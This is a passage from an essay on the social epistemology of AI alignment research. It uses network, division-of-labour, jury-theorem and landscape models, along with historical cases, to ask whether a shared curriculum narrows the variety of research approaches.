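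Suppose again that the established method succeeds half the time and the new one 60% of the time, though nobody knows the second figure. Ten researchers each hold a Beta(3, 2) belief about the new method's success rate. The mean is 0.6, so all of them are testing it. Then a shared reading reports three successes in ten trials. Anyone who reads it moves to Beta(6, 9), with a mean of 0.4, and stops testing. If all ten read it, testing ends and no new results can correct the mistake.

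If only five read it, the other five keep testing. Suppose each of them runs ten trials and 30 of the 50 succeed, which is the average outcome. Readers who hear these results update to Beta(36, 29), with a mean of 0.55, and start testing again. They would do so after any result of at least 27 successes, which has an 84% chance.

The shared reading does harm even if the network stays the same. Links help the readers recover, because they return only if the other five researchers' results reach them. If a shared reading has misled part of a community, cutting links, as Zollman suggests, would leave those people misled for longer.

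Whether researchers have seen the same evidence also matters. With these numbers, a researcher stops after seeing four or fewer successes in ten trials. The table compares three ways the ten researchers could get their first evidence.

| What each researcher sees | Chance that all ten stop |
|---|---|
| The same report of ten trials | 17% |
| All ten researchers' results, ten trials each | 1.7% |
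| Only their own ten trials | About 1 in 60 million |

Sharing all results is riskier than sharing none, as Zollman found, but it is ten times safer than relying on one small report. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much evidence a reading is based on. A review of 100 independent trials would mislead its readers no more often than full sharing does. The number of readers does not change the risk. If a thousand people with the same opinion read the same report of ten trials, the chance that all of them stop is still 17%.

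A course can also change researchers' starting beliefs without presenting any evidence, for example by giving one approach three weeks and another a paragraph. In Zollman's 2007 simulations, researchers tested the new method only if they put the probability that it was better above 0.5. Ten random starting beliefs would all be below 0.5 only about once in a thousand runs, so somebody almost always tested it. If a course gives everyone the same mild doubt, nobody tests the new method, whereas everyone does if their shared belief is slightly above 0.5.

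A course also links researchers through discussion groups and introductions, but perhaps few of these links matter here. Researchers can already read each other's work on the Alignment Forum, so the network would be dense without any course. A curriculum seems more likely to influence researchers by giving them the same evidence and starting beliefs.

Everyone in the model knows that both methods exist, so the model leaves out how a reading list affects which approaches people have heard of. A link to someone who works on an approach missing from the list could counter that effect at once.

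Measuring such effects requires tracking diversity over time, but the effective number of approaches describes only a single moment. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses a suitable measure in a setting similar to a common curriculum. It compares simulated communities that differ only in whether their members can consult one AI system, which gives everyone the same best-practice advice. Each round, the simulation calculates the average number of decisions on which two members differ, across all pairs. The sum of these averages over a whole run reflects both how much diversity there was and how long it lasted.

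### Only hard problems

Zollman (2007) says that the three networks rank in the same order for any parameter settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried a much wider range of settings and found that the difference often disappears. They define the Zollman effect as the cycle's success rate minus the complete network's.

When ten researchers each run 1,000 trials per round, the size of the effect depends on how much better the new method is. In the table, an experiment points the wrong way if the new method succeeds in fewer than 500 of the 1,000 trials.

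| Success rate of the new method | Chance that one experiment points the wrong way | Zollman effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | About 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 25% | Less than 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | None |

At 0.501, a single experiment is hardly better than tossing a coin, so misleading series of results are common. At 0.525 they are rare, and the complete network almost always gets the right answer.

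The effect also shrinks with more data per round and with a larger community. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, a delay few communities would accept for less than one percentage point of reliability.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, so the original result may hold in every setting but be too small to detect in most. They also object to the remedy, because the effect appears when good data are scarce, and it seems odd to respond to a shortage of data by giving each researcher less of it. They would rather have some researchers keep testing options that look unpromising, or have the community demand more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory, since either approach lets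 everyone use all the available data.

Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 handbook chapter, accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. People solve easy problems on their own, so keeping a variety of approaches helps little. For hard problems, Zollman still regards the benefit of diversity as one of the field's central findings, and notes that it also appears in models with many more than two options.

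### Is alignment hard in this sense?

In the model, a problem is hard when the options are nearly equal or when researchers have little data to tell them apart. Much alignment work does not look hard by that standard. For example, a team comparing two ways of training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests can test both on thousands of prompts in a day. For questions like this, wide sharing probably speeds up learning at little risk.

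Choosing between whole approaches is different because researchers in, for example, interpretability and agent foundations have no common test for comparing their success rates. A line of theory may also take years to produce anything its supporters would count as a success or a failure. Some approaches have few researchers, so little evidence about them arrives each year. In the model, the Zollman effect is strong under similar conditions.

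The field's growth should make the problem easier, but only if newcomers hold different opinions and test different approaches. Large communities do well in the simulations because members' starting beliefs are random, so about half of them work on the new method. If a thousand newcomers all start out doubtful of an approach, none of them will test it, and they will produce no evidence about it.

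Alignment also has a difficulty that the model leaves out. Experiments in the model are noisy but right on average, so running more of them always helps. Alignment researchers care most about how future systems will behave, but they have to study present ones. If tests on present systems are biased against an approach, repeating them will make the whole community more confident in the wrong answer, no matter who shares results with whom. Only people with a different idea of what to test would notice the bias.

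### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's 2010 article gave a historical example that many philosophers have repeated. Doctors once had two explanations of stomach ulcers, acid and bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people. In the standard history, as Šešelja and Straßer describe it in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers pursued both hypotheses until Palmer's study and then abandoned the bacterial one for about thirty years. They returned to it after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, which won them a Nobel Prize. Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the bacterium well. If this history is right, one influential study halted a good line of research for decades because so many researchers read it.

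Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there had been much research on the bacterial hypothesis for Palmer's study to end. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published from 1943 to 1953, just before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed it among several others, while 145 papers contained the word "acid" or a word that includes it. Most researchers seem to have dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published.

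A wider search by Radomski and colleagues supports this. They found 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers from 1943–1953, of which 10 also contained a word beginning with "bacter". For 1954–1964, they found 3,251 papers, of which 13 contained such a word. The share was about 0.4% in both periods, so these counts give no sign of a fall after Palmer's study. The counts are only a rough guide, since most of the ten earlier papers had nothing to do with the hypothesis. The searches also covered only English-language papers in a single database, and they can't show when the decline began.

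Scientists had other reasons to lose interest in bacteria. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their findings. From 1943 surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work. Many doctors blamed stress, partly because ulcers became so common among soldiers during the Second World War.

Radomski and colleagues add that other examples may be hard to find. A suitable example would be a community that pursued the better theory and then gave it up mainly because misleading results had spread widely. When scientists reject a good theory too early, usually some of them dissent and a controversy follows. Wide circulation also exposes a study to more critics, which is one of the main benefits of sharing results. Zollman's model leaves this out because nobody in it can find a flaw in someone else's experiment.

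The Zollman effect therefore has no confirmed historical example, and the argument for it rests on simulations and some experiments with human groups. The ulcer case may still be a warning about narrowing. Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing in the 1950s, when hardly anyone pursued it. If Radomski and colleagues are right, researchers drifted away from it as other explanations and treatments became more attractive. An approach missing from a syllabus could decline in the same way, with no single result that people could later recognise as the mistake.

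### Learning from other people's verdicts

In the models so far, researchers share their results. Newcomers to a field often learn only which approaches other people have chosen, which is less informative. In his handbook chapter, Zollman uses a bag of marbles to explain how choices alone can mislead a group of perfectly rational people. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces whether they think the bag holds more red or more blue. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red".

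The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Adding your own draw makes the count either three to three or four to two for red, so you already have reason to say "red". You learn very little from the third person's announcement, because that person would have said "red" after hearing the first two, whatever their own draw. You say "red", and everyone after you does the same. The group may be wrong even when its combined draws would have given the right answer. Economists call this an information cascade. A cascade can last only if nobody's private evidence is strong enough to outweigh the announcements.

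Suppose a newcomer sees forty people working on interpretability and two on agent foundations. The forty people's choice is a strong argument for interpretability if each of them weighed the evidence, but a weak one if most of them followed the first few. The newcomer can't tell from the numbers how they chose, and neither can someone who builds a syllabus from whatever is popular.

Yet verdicts can also carry information that would otherwise not reach other researchers. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated researchers who each hold two theories, a set of predictions for each theory, and a degree of support for one over the other. They used a simplified version of an eighteenth-century dispute about whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston, in which case the material should lose mass, or takes up oxygen,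 in which case it should gain mass.

In one experiment, the oxygen theory was right. Eight researchers measured gas uptake, for which the oxygen theory and its rival initially made the same prediction, and eight measured the change in mass, for which the theories initially made opposite predictions. When everyone shared predictions but kept their support for the theories private, the mass group came to favour oxygen and the gas group came to favour its rival. When they also shared their support, both groups favoured oxygen. To favour oxygen, the gas group needed to know how well the theory had done against evidence they had not seen, as well as what it predicted.

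The two models lead to different conclusions about verdicts partly because the verdicts contain different amounts of information. A person who draws a marble says only "red" or "blue", which hides how strong the evidence was. The researchers in the simulation by Hallgren and colleagues report degrees of support that reflect all their evidence so far. Evidence also keeps arriving in that simulation whatever the researchers believe, so a theory can recover after everyone has turned against it, which can't happen in Zollman's model.

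A course that explains how an approach works without ranking it may leave participants' preferences much as they were. Ranking approaches without giving reasons is riskier, because participants may later repeat the ranking as their own judgement, and people who hear it from several of them may count one opinion many times.

### Exploration, bias and distrust

Factors other than fewer links and strong opinions can also preserve a variety of approaches in bandit models. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, survey these alternatives and assess which of them a real scientific community could use.

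In one family of models, researchers explore with a fixed probability, meaning they sometimes test a method they believe is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues report that when eight researchers explored 5% of the time, they did better in a cycle, where each shares results with two neighbors. When they explored 35% of the time, they did better in a complete network, where everyone shares results with everyone. But each explorer alone bears the loss from trying what looks like a worse method, while everyone benefits from the results, so individuals tend to explore too little. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) stresses that such groups need exploration even when their members may explore for themselves.

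Confirmation bias can have a similar effect. In some simulations, researchers are more likely to engage with evidence that fits what they already believe. Groups with a mild form of this bias do better than groups without it, because their members stay with a theory longer than the evidence they know of justifies. In other versions, the bias splits the community into lasting camps and prevents it from learning.

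Distrust between groups also slows the spread of results. In a model described by Wu and O'Connor, moderate distrust between two groups improved learning, but very high distrust harmed it because so little information passed between them. In another model, a dominant group ignores a marginalized one, which still listens to everyone. The marginalized group tends to reach the truth more often because it sees all the data, while the dominant group sees less and spends longer testing a variety of theories. Researchers in an unorthodox direction may be in a similar position if they read mainstream work and mainstream researchers don't read theirs, though the field gains little from what they learn if nobody listens to them.

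Distrust does more damage when it depends on what people believe. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model in *Scientific Polarization* (2017), researchers give less weight to evidence from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own. They had in mind disputes such as the one over Lyme disease, in which some doctors and researchers stopped trusting each other's evidence. The people who most need to hear a result therefore discount it most. A community can end up with two stable camps, one of which is wrong and no longer learns from the other. Distrust between arbitrary groups is less harmful because each group can contain people with either belief, so someone in it may still be testing the better method.

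Polarization of this kind preserves variety, and the effective number of approaches might stay high. But the field loses the benefit of that variety, because successes in one camp don't change what the other does. Alignment researchers often form groups around approaches, so any distrust between those groups would follow differences in belief. A common curriculum might help. If people in every camp have studied the same basic arguments, they may find each other's evidence easier to understand and trust, as Bernardi hoped.

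A wish to fit in, however, is harmful in most of these models. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), also by Weatherall and O'Connor, models researchers who prefer the better method but also want to do what their neighbours do. Conformity generally made an accurate consensus less likely, and it could also produce stable polarization. Someone who privately favours the better method may not use it if their neighbours use the other one, so nobody sees the results that might have changed the neighbours' minds. In alignment, a participant could finish a course still convinced that an omitted approach is promising, yet choose a more common project to fit in with the cohort. A survey of participants' beliefs would then miss the narrowing in their research.

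## Models of how to divide effort, and the case for shared training

Researchers can agree on which approach is best and still have good reason to work on different ones. A common curriculum could therefore make participants' beliefs more alike without narrowing research, as long as some of them work on an approach they rate second. The philosopher Philip Kitcher used the term "division of cognitive labour" for the way a community spreads its researchers over rival approaches.

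Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They agree that any one chemist has a better chance with X-ray crystallography than with guesswork and model-building, so they all use crystallography. But they could find this structure only by model-building, so they never find it.

Kitcher also gives two historical examples. Joseph Priestley went on defending the phlogiston theory in the 1790s, when almost every other chemist had given it up. In the 1920s and 1930s Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that it needed impossibly large forces. Priestley turned out to be wrong and du Toit right, but Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for having a few people like them.

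Kitcher argues that scientists who care only about having true beliefs have no reason to spend time on a theory that is probably false. Saying that they should believe the better-supported theory but may pursue another therefore doesn't explain why they would pursue the other one. They have a reason if they belong to a community and want it to succeed.

### Spreading researchers by marginal return

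A community has the best chance of success if each additional researcher joins the approach where they raise that chance most. Suppose *n* researchers would succeed with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) on the main approach and 0.2(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) on a rival. The ceilings, 0.6 and 0.2, are the chances of success with unlimited staff. An approach reaches 63% of its ceiling with 20 researchers and 86% with 40.

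The table shows what a field of 100 people can achieve if the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

| On the main approach | On the rival | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.641 |
| 68 | 32 | 0.647 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.633 |

Even if everyone in this field agrees that the main approach is three times as promising as its rival, the field should still put about a third of its people on the rival. The hundredth person on the main approach adds only 0.0002 to the chance of success, but would add about 0.004 as the first person on the rival. The field doesn't need to find the exact best split, since even an equal division does better than putting everyone on the main approach.

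Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, which makes a second method more valuable. Under that assumption, his formula for the best split puts 61 people on the main method and 39 on the rival.

Whether a field should divide its effort depends on its size. With these numbers, and if successes are independent, a field of fewer than about 36 people should work only on the main approach, because one more person there still adds more than they would as the rival's first researcher. A larger field should divide, so growth is a reason to take up approaches that a small field was right to leave alone. BlueDot's course dropped agent foundations while the field was growing. That may have been sensible for other reasons, but the growth was an argument for keeping it.

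All this assumes diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4: The Law of Logarithmic Returns*, argues that in fields made up of many dissimilar problems, results grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, and cites data on drug approvals and the history of research. If the two approaches had logarithmic returns weighted 0.6 and 0.2, the best split would be 75 to 25. Scherer, in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it is worth supporting more approaches when each is less likely to succeed and when success would bring larger benefits. Many alignment researchers would say both conditions hold in their field.

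### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

Nobody assigns scientists to approaches, but Kitcher argues that ambition can help spread them out. If whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to win it, a crowded approach becomes less attractive because more people are competing for the same prize. When each approach has its own prize, the field in the example settles at 85 people on the main approach and 15 on the rival. Its chance of success is then 0.635, so self-interest produces about three quarters of the gain from the best split.

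Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies this reasoning to the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and explains the custom as a way to allocate resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the argument assumes findings can be replicated, while the custom discourages scientists from trying to replicate them.

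Kitcher's mechanism can also fail when an approach needs many people before it makes much progress. Suppose an approach reaches its maximum chance of success with 20 people, but the first few achieve little. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, a single person who left the main approach would have about a 0.15% chance of winning, compared with 0.6% if they stayed. Nobody moves, even though the field would gain if 20 people did. If five people moved together, each would have slightly more than a 0.6% chance, and others would then want to join them. Kitcher therefore sees some value in laboratory directors who can take their students with them. In alignment, a mentor who brings several fellows to an unorthodox approach could play the same role.

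The larger difficulty for alignment is that the prize in these models comes after success. Alignment researchers mostly depend on fellowships, jobs and grants, which selection panels award to people whose plans look promising, long before anyone knows whether an approach works. An approach with few researchers attracts ambitious people only if the panel will fund it. If the panel learned the field from the same readings as the applicants, it may undervalue the same approaches they do.

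*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) found that competitors may choose projects that are too similar even when there is a prize for success, and concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". An invented example shows why. Two researchers each have a 40% chance of success, and they split a prize of 1 if both succeed. If their projects always succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 0.4, and each researcher expects to win 0.2. If the projects are independent, the chance rises to 0.64, and each expects 0.32. Suppose one researcher could make the projects independent by switching to an unusual method, at a cost of 0.15. Before that cost, society would gain 0.24, but the researcher who switches would gain only 0.12, because the other half of the benefit goes to the competitor. Neither researcher switches, because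 the cost is greater than their own gain.

### Two approaches that share an assumption

Similarity between research approaches matters even if nobody is competing. The main approach and its alternative might both assume, for instance, that methods which work on today's AI systems will also work on far more capable ones. If that assumption is false, both approaches fail.

To see the effect of the shared assumption alone, keep each approach's overall chance of success as it was. With 80 people on the main approach and 20 on the rival, these chances are *p*₁ = 0.589 and *p*₂ = 0.126. If the assumption is true with probability *q*, and the approaches are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

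*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂/*q*.

The last term is the chance that both succeed, in which case the second success adds nothing. It grows as *q* falls, because successes become concentrated in cases where the assumption is true.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance of at least one success | Gain over putting all 100 on the main approach | Ceiling at which an independent rival would bring the same gain |
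|---|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 0.641 | 4.5 points | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.622 | 2.6 points | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.609 | 1.3 points | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.591 | −0.5 points | 0.01 |

In the last row, the main approach nearly always works if the assumption is true, so the rival is rarely needed in the cases where it could help. Moving 20 people to the rival slightly lowers the field's chances of success.

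The last column is relevant to unorthodox directions. If the shared assumption has a 70% chance of being true, a rival that depends on it and has a ceiling of 20% is worth no more to the field than an independent rival with a ceiling of 8%. A panel that judges each proposal separately would always prefer the rival with the 20% ceiling. An approach that most researchers think unlikely to work can therefore be a good use of 20 people if it would fail for different reasons than the others.

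This shows another limit of the effective number of approaches, which counts two approaches as fully distinct even if one discovery could undermine both. Most of the readings in Ngo's syllabus assumed deep learning. A field spread evenly over ten approaches that all make that assumption would have an effective number of 10, but much less protection than ten approaches with independent assumptions would give.

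### When everyone has read the same thing

A shared source can also undermine a field's judgements about what to support. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 100,000 people who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in eight billion cases.

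Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, argue that real groups are never this reliable, because common causes influence their members' judgements even if the members never talk to each other. Their example is a government that asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming. The economists have all seen the same figures and rely on similar theories, so if the figures are misleading, most of the economists will be wrong.

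Suppose a field's standard text on some question has an 80% chance of being sound and is otherwise misleading. Its readers answer the question correctly 70% of the time if the text is sound and 30% of the time if it is misleading. The table compares people who all read that text with people who each read a different text with the same chance of being sound.

| Number of people | Majority right, one shared text | Majority right, separate texts |
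|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 101 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1,001 | 0.80 | Above 0.999 |

When everyone reads the same text, adding readers helps until the majority judges correctly whenever the text is sound. The remaining errors come from the text, so more readers can't remove them.

A large group can do worse than a single person. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example with two equally common kinds of problem. Each person is right 99% of the time on the easier kind and 49% of the time on the harder kind. One person is right 74% of the time overall, but a very large group is right only about 50% of the time, because its majority is almost always wrong on the harder problems.

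But the same example supports education. If training raised each person's accuracy on the harder problems from 49% to 51%, the majority in a large enough group would be right on almost all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education, which Condorcet's theorem had made seem unimportant, can raise the upper limit on a group's performance. A course could raise that limit by teaching participants to find the weak points in a reading, or lower it by teaching them to trust the reading.

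A group's accuracy also depends on how often its members defer to a leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* reports that a very large group whose members would each be right with probability *p* on their own still reaches the truth if each copies an opinion leader's vote with a probability below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For *p* = 0.7, the limit is about 29%. If members copy more often than that, they can no longer outvote a leader who is wrong.

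Researchers don't settle questions by majority vote, and an experiment can overturn a view that everybody holds. So the theorems fit best where experiments provide little evidence, such as when a panel of experts advises on which approaches a syllabus should include. Interviewing 50 experts instead of 10 adds little if they all rely on the same few arguments.

### Searching for better approaches

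The models so far fix the approaches in advance, but in another family of models researchers search a landscape. Each point is a possible approach, and its height is the value of what researchers would learn there. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) compared researchers who ignore everyone else, followers who are drawn to approaches others have tried, and mavericks who avoid those approaches. Groups of followers did worse than researchers who ignored everyone else, while groups of mavericks did far better. In mixed groups, the mavericks helped the followers achieve more.

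Critics have challenged both the result and its interpretation. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2014) points out that if mavericks are best, everyone should be a maverick, which is not a division of labour, and attributes the result to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's own model, a mix of people who explore new areas and people who work out known ones helps, but only if researchers can move to new topics fairly freely and know something about work unlike their own. The benefit grows as they become more flexible and better informed. This is a point in favour of a broad survey course, since someone who has read only about their own approach can't respond to what people in other areas find.

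In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions about dividing labour resulted from errors, and showed that seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. They also doubt that learning from others helps much when the epistemic landscape is complex.

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem about problem-solvers who each improve a solution until they get stuck, then pass it on to the next. Under certain conditions, a large enough group picked at random almost surely does better than an equally large group of the best individual solvers. The theorem is often quoted as proof that diversity beats ability, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the conclusion is close to being an assumption. The conditions require that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the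 best answer, another in the population can improve on it. A large random group contains every kind of solver, so it never gets stuck, while the best individuals in a huge population are all copies of one solver and get stuck in the same places.

Thompson's objection doesn't refute the modest point that copies of an excellent researcher add little to the original. But the theorem can't show whether an unorthodox researcher can improve on the others' work, because it assumes that somebody always can.

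Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, obtained a less obvious result with an NK landscape of more than a million possible solutions, where the parts of a solution depend on each other. In each simulated community, 100 researchers alternated between making small changes to their own solutions and copying from people they were linked to. In one community, everyone copied the best solution they could see. In the other, each researcher copied a randomly chosen person who was doing better than they were.

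The second community ended up with better solutions on average, though it was slower and did worse at the start. When everyone copies the best available solution, nobody works on one that starts out slightly worse but might end up better. The result held in more than 74% of the settings Wu tried, and in all of those where researchers did not copy in every round. If they copied too often, they abandoned promising solutions before developing them fully.

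Communities that copied the best solution did worse when more of their members were connected to each other, but the other communities were hardly affected. Wu's rule may therefore be more practical than asking researchers to read less of each other's work. Each person also gives up little by following it, since nobody ever switches to something worse than what they have. But people still have an incentive to break it, because in mixed communities, those who copied the best solution did better early on and later benefited from what the others had explored.

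A course could encourage something like Wu's rule by presenting several credible approaches without saying which is best, but that might not be enough. Researchers in Wu's model choose a person to copy, so a solution that many people hold is more likely to spread. A participant who likewise picks a mentor at random will usually end up on a popular approach, because most mentors work on popular approaches.

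### Kuhn's case for uniform training

The best-known argument for training scientists in the same way comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In a 1959 lecture and in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn observed that science students learn mainly from textbooks and rarely read original sources or compare rival schools. They work through problems the field has already solved and learn to treat new problems as similar to those. Kuhn called such model solutions, and the commitments that come with them, a paradigm. He granted that this education is narrow and rigid, but thought it prepares people well to make discoveries.

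One of Kuhn's reasons is that agreement on the basics makes specialised work possible. Researchers who don't have to defend their starting points in every paper can spend years on a measurement that would interest nobody outside the field. They can also build expensive equipment for it, because they are confident the result will matter.

Kuhn also argued that people notice an anomaly only if they know precisely what to expect. Astronomers calculated that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity later explained the discrepancy. Astronomers could detect something so small only because generations of them had accepted Newton's theory and worked out its consequences in detail. A group with several rival theories and only rough predictions from each would not have noticed it. On this view, scientists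 can eventually overthrow a theory because they were thoroughly trained in it.

Scientists with the same training can still make different choices. Kitcher credits Kuhn with raising the problem of how a community should divide its labour. Kuhn's answer was that scientists share standards such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth, but weigh them differently. They can therefore disagree about a new theory, and the community pursues both the new theory and the existing one.

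Shared training also has more ordinary benefits. A common vocabulary saves time, which was part of Bernardi's case for the alignment course. People who know the literature are less likely to spend a year on an already refuted idea. They can also criticise each other's work in detail, whereas someone who doesn't understand an approach can only dismiss it or take it on trust.

The model of 100 researchers gives a rough idea of what these benefits are worth. Suppose training makes everyone twice as productive, so that *n* people achieve what 2*n* did before.

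| Field | Chance of success before training | Chance of success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, all on the main approach | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 100 people, all on the main approach | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| 100 people, split 80 to 20 | 0.641 | 0.669 |

Training helps the small field most, because it is short of labour. In the large field, it achieves almost nothing if everyone works on the main approach, which is already close to its ceiling. If training doubled everyone's productivity but also drew the 20 people away from the rival approach, the field's chance of success would fall from 0.641 to 0.600.

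The answer would be different if training raised the ceiling. If the main approach had a ceiling of 0.65, 100 people working on it alone would have about a 0.65 chance of success, slightly more than the untrained field with its 80–20 split. Kuhn's argument about anomalies suggests that training could have this effect, since a field that discovers its basic mistakes can achieve things that extra labour alone could not. The trade-off therefore depends largely on whether common training helps a field find its mistakes or only speeds up the work it is already doing.

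### Does alignment have a paradigm?

Kuhn was describing fields with an established achievement to build on, and he thought earlier stages of a science look different. Before Newton, for example, writers on optics belonged to competing schools, and each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. That resembles alignment in 2020, when newcomers had to build their own framework. But in Kuhn's account, the schools disappeared because one of them produced work impressive enough to win over the next generation, and the textbooks came afterwards. A common curriculum introduced before any such achievement could produce agreement without the evidence to justify it.

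Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic" for this reason. They disagree about the definition of alignment, and they have no very powerful aligned system to use as a model solution. Few of the field's general arguments give predictions as exact as those about Mercury, so teaching them to everyone would not make anomalies easy to see.

Parts of the field look more mature. Interpretability researchers study the same kinds of networks with many of the same techniques, and a newcomer can learn by reproducing a published result. AI control researchers can test a safeguard by having colleagues try to get past it. In these areas, Kuhn's case for shared training seems sound. It doesn't follow that everyone entering the field should be taught one account of the whole problem, because a technique's success in interpretability is little evidence about whether agent foundations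 research describes agents correctly.

Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic about how well alignment researchers' efforts combine. Soares argues that researchers with the vision to lead don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would need far more than a quarter of the time to finish the job. Each new one tends to set off in a new direction. For example, Soares thinks the research programmes of Paul Christiano and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky do not speed each other up. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double a leader's pace, but Soares tried several times to get leading researchers to push in one direction, without success.

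Soares considers this a normal way for a field to develop, because there are a great many possible directions and people's intuitions differ. The worry is that it could take too long. If every programme needed 30 years of work to succeed, starting more of them would not bring the solution any sooner, though it would still protect against failure. If ten independent programmes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

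This is one person's impression, and it concerns people who lead new programmes. It applies less well to experimental work, where a larger team can run more tests. If Soares is right about the leaders, two of Kuhn's benefits mostly disappear at that level, because their programmes have too little in common to gain much from a shared foundation and few of them are duplicating each other's work. A curriculum that persuaded a potential leader to join an existing programme would give that programme an assistant, but the field would lose a new research direction.

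Yet Soares also suggests that the first generation of researchers may be unable to see which approaches work. In mathematics and physics, he notes, sometimes only people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier programmes have developed the necessary intuitions. This supports teaching newcomers a shared history of the field, including the approaches it has abandoned. A reading list limited to the most active research agendas would omit much of that history.

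## Experiments on groups and on people shown the same examples

The models give different results on whether contact between researchers helps, partly because they are built on different assumptions about how people search and whom they copy. Experimenters can test these assumptions by giving a group a problem with a hidden best answer and controlling whose attempts each person sees.

These experiments resemble research only loosely. A game usually lasts well under an hour, and a computer scores each attempt immediately. A player who explores without success loses a little money, whereas a researcher might lose a fellowship. In most of the games below, the same attempt always earns the same score, so they test the Zollman effect only indirectly, because that effect depends on unlucky results. They are better tests of the models in which people search a landscape of possible solutions.

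### Searching a map

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers. Each guess earned a score, which the player's neighbours in the network could also see. In one experiment, group members tended to settle on similar solutions even when a different solution was just as good. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that it has found the only good answer. Wu and O'Connor list this study among those that favour less connected groups.

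The best-known opposing result comes from *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), which reports 256 web experiments with groups of 16. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the game in detail. Players spent 15 rounds searching a hidden map with one highest peak and several lower ones. In each round they chose a position, learned its payoff, and saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Across the eight networks used, the average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 in the most efficient network, where discoveries spread fastest, to 3.87 in the least efficient.

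People in groups did better than people searching alone, and efficient networks did better than inefficient ones. An earlier simulation had predicted that inefficient networks would do better on maps with many peaks. When He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the human games, they found a difference of about 8 points per player per round between the most and least efficient networks. But there were only eight networks, and when they averaged the games for each one, the relationship was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

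Mason and Watts thought the simulation had gone wrong because real people copy only partly and imprecisely. In 54% of cases, players in the human games chose a position close to one a neighbour had just tried. The average distance between players fell from 43 to 10 on a map about 100 positions wide, so the groups never gathered completely in one place.

This experiment also doesn't test Zollman's finding that denser networks do worse, because Mason and Watts gave every player three neighbours in every network and varied only how many steps information had to travel between players.

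In a talk about what appears to be the same game, Mason (2011) said that players did better individually by using solutions others had found, but the group did better if they explored. This is the same incentive problem as in the models where researchers leave the exploring to others.

### When early choices close off later ones

A player on the map can move to any position in one turn, so a group stuck on a low peak can still find a higher one with a lucky guess. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a game in which changing direction is harder.

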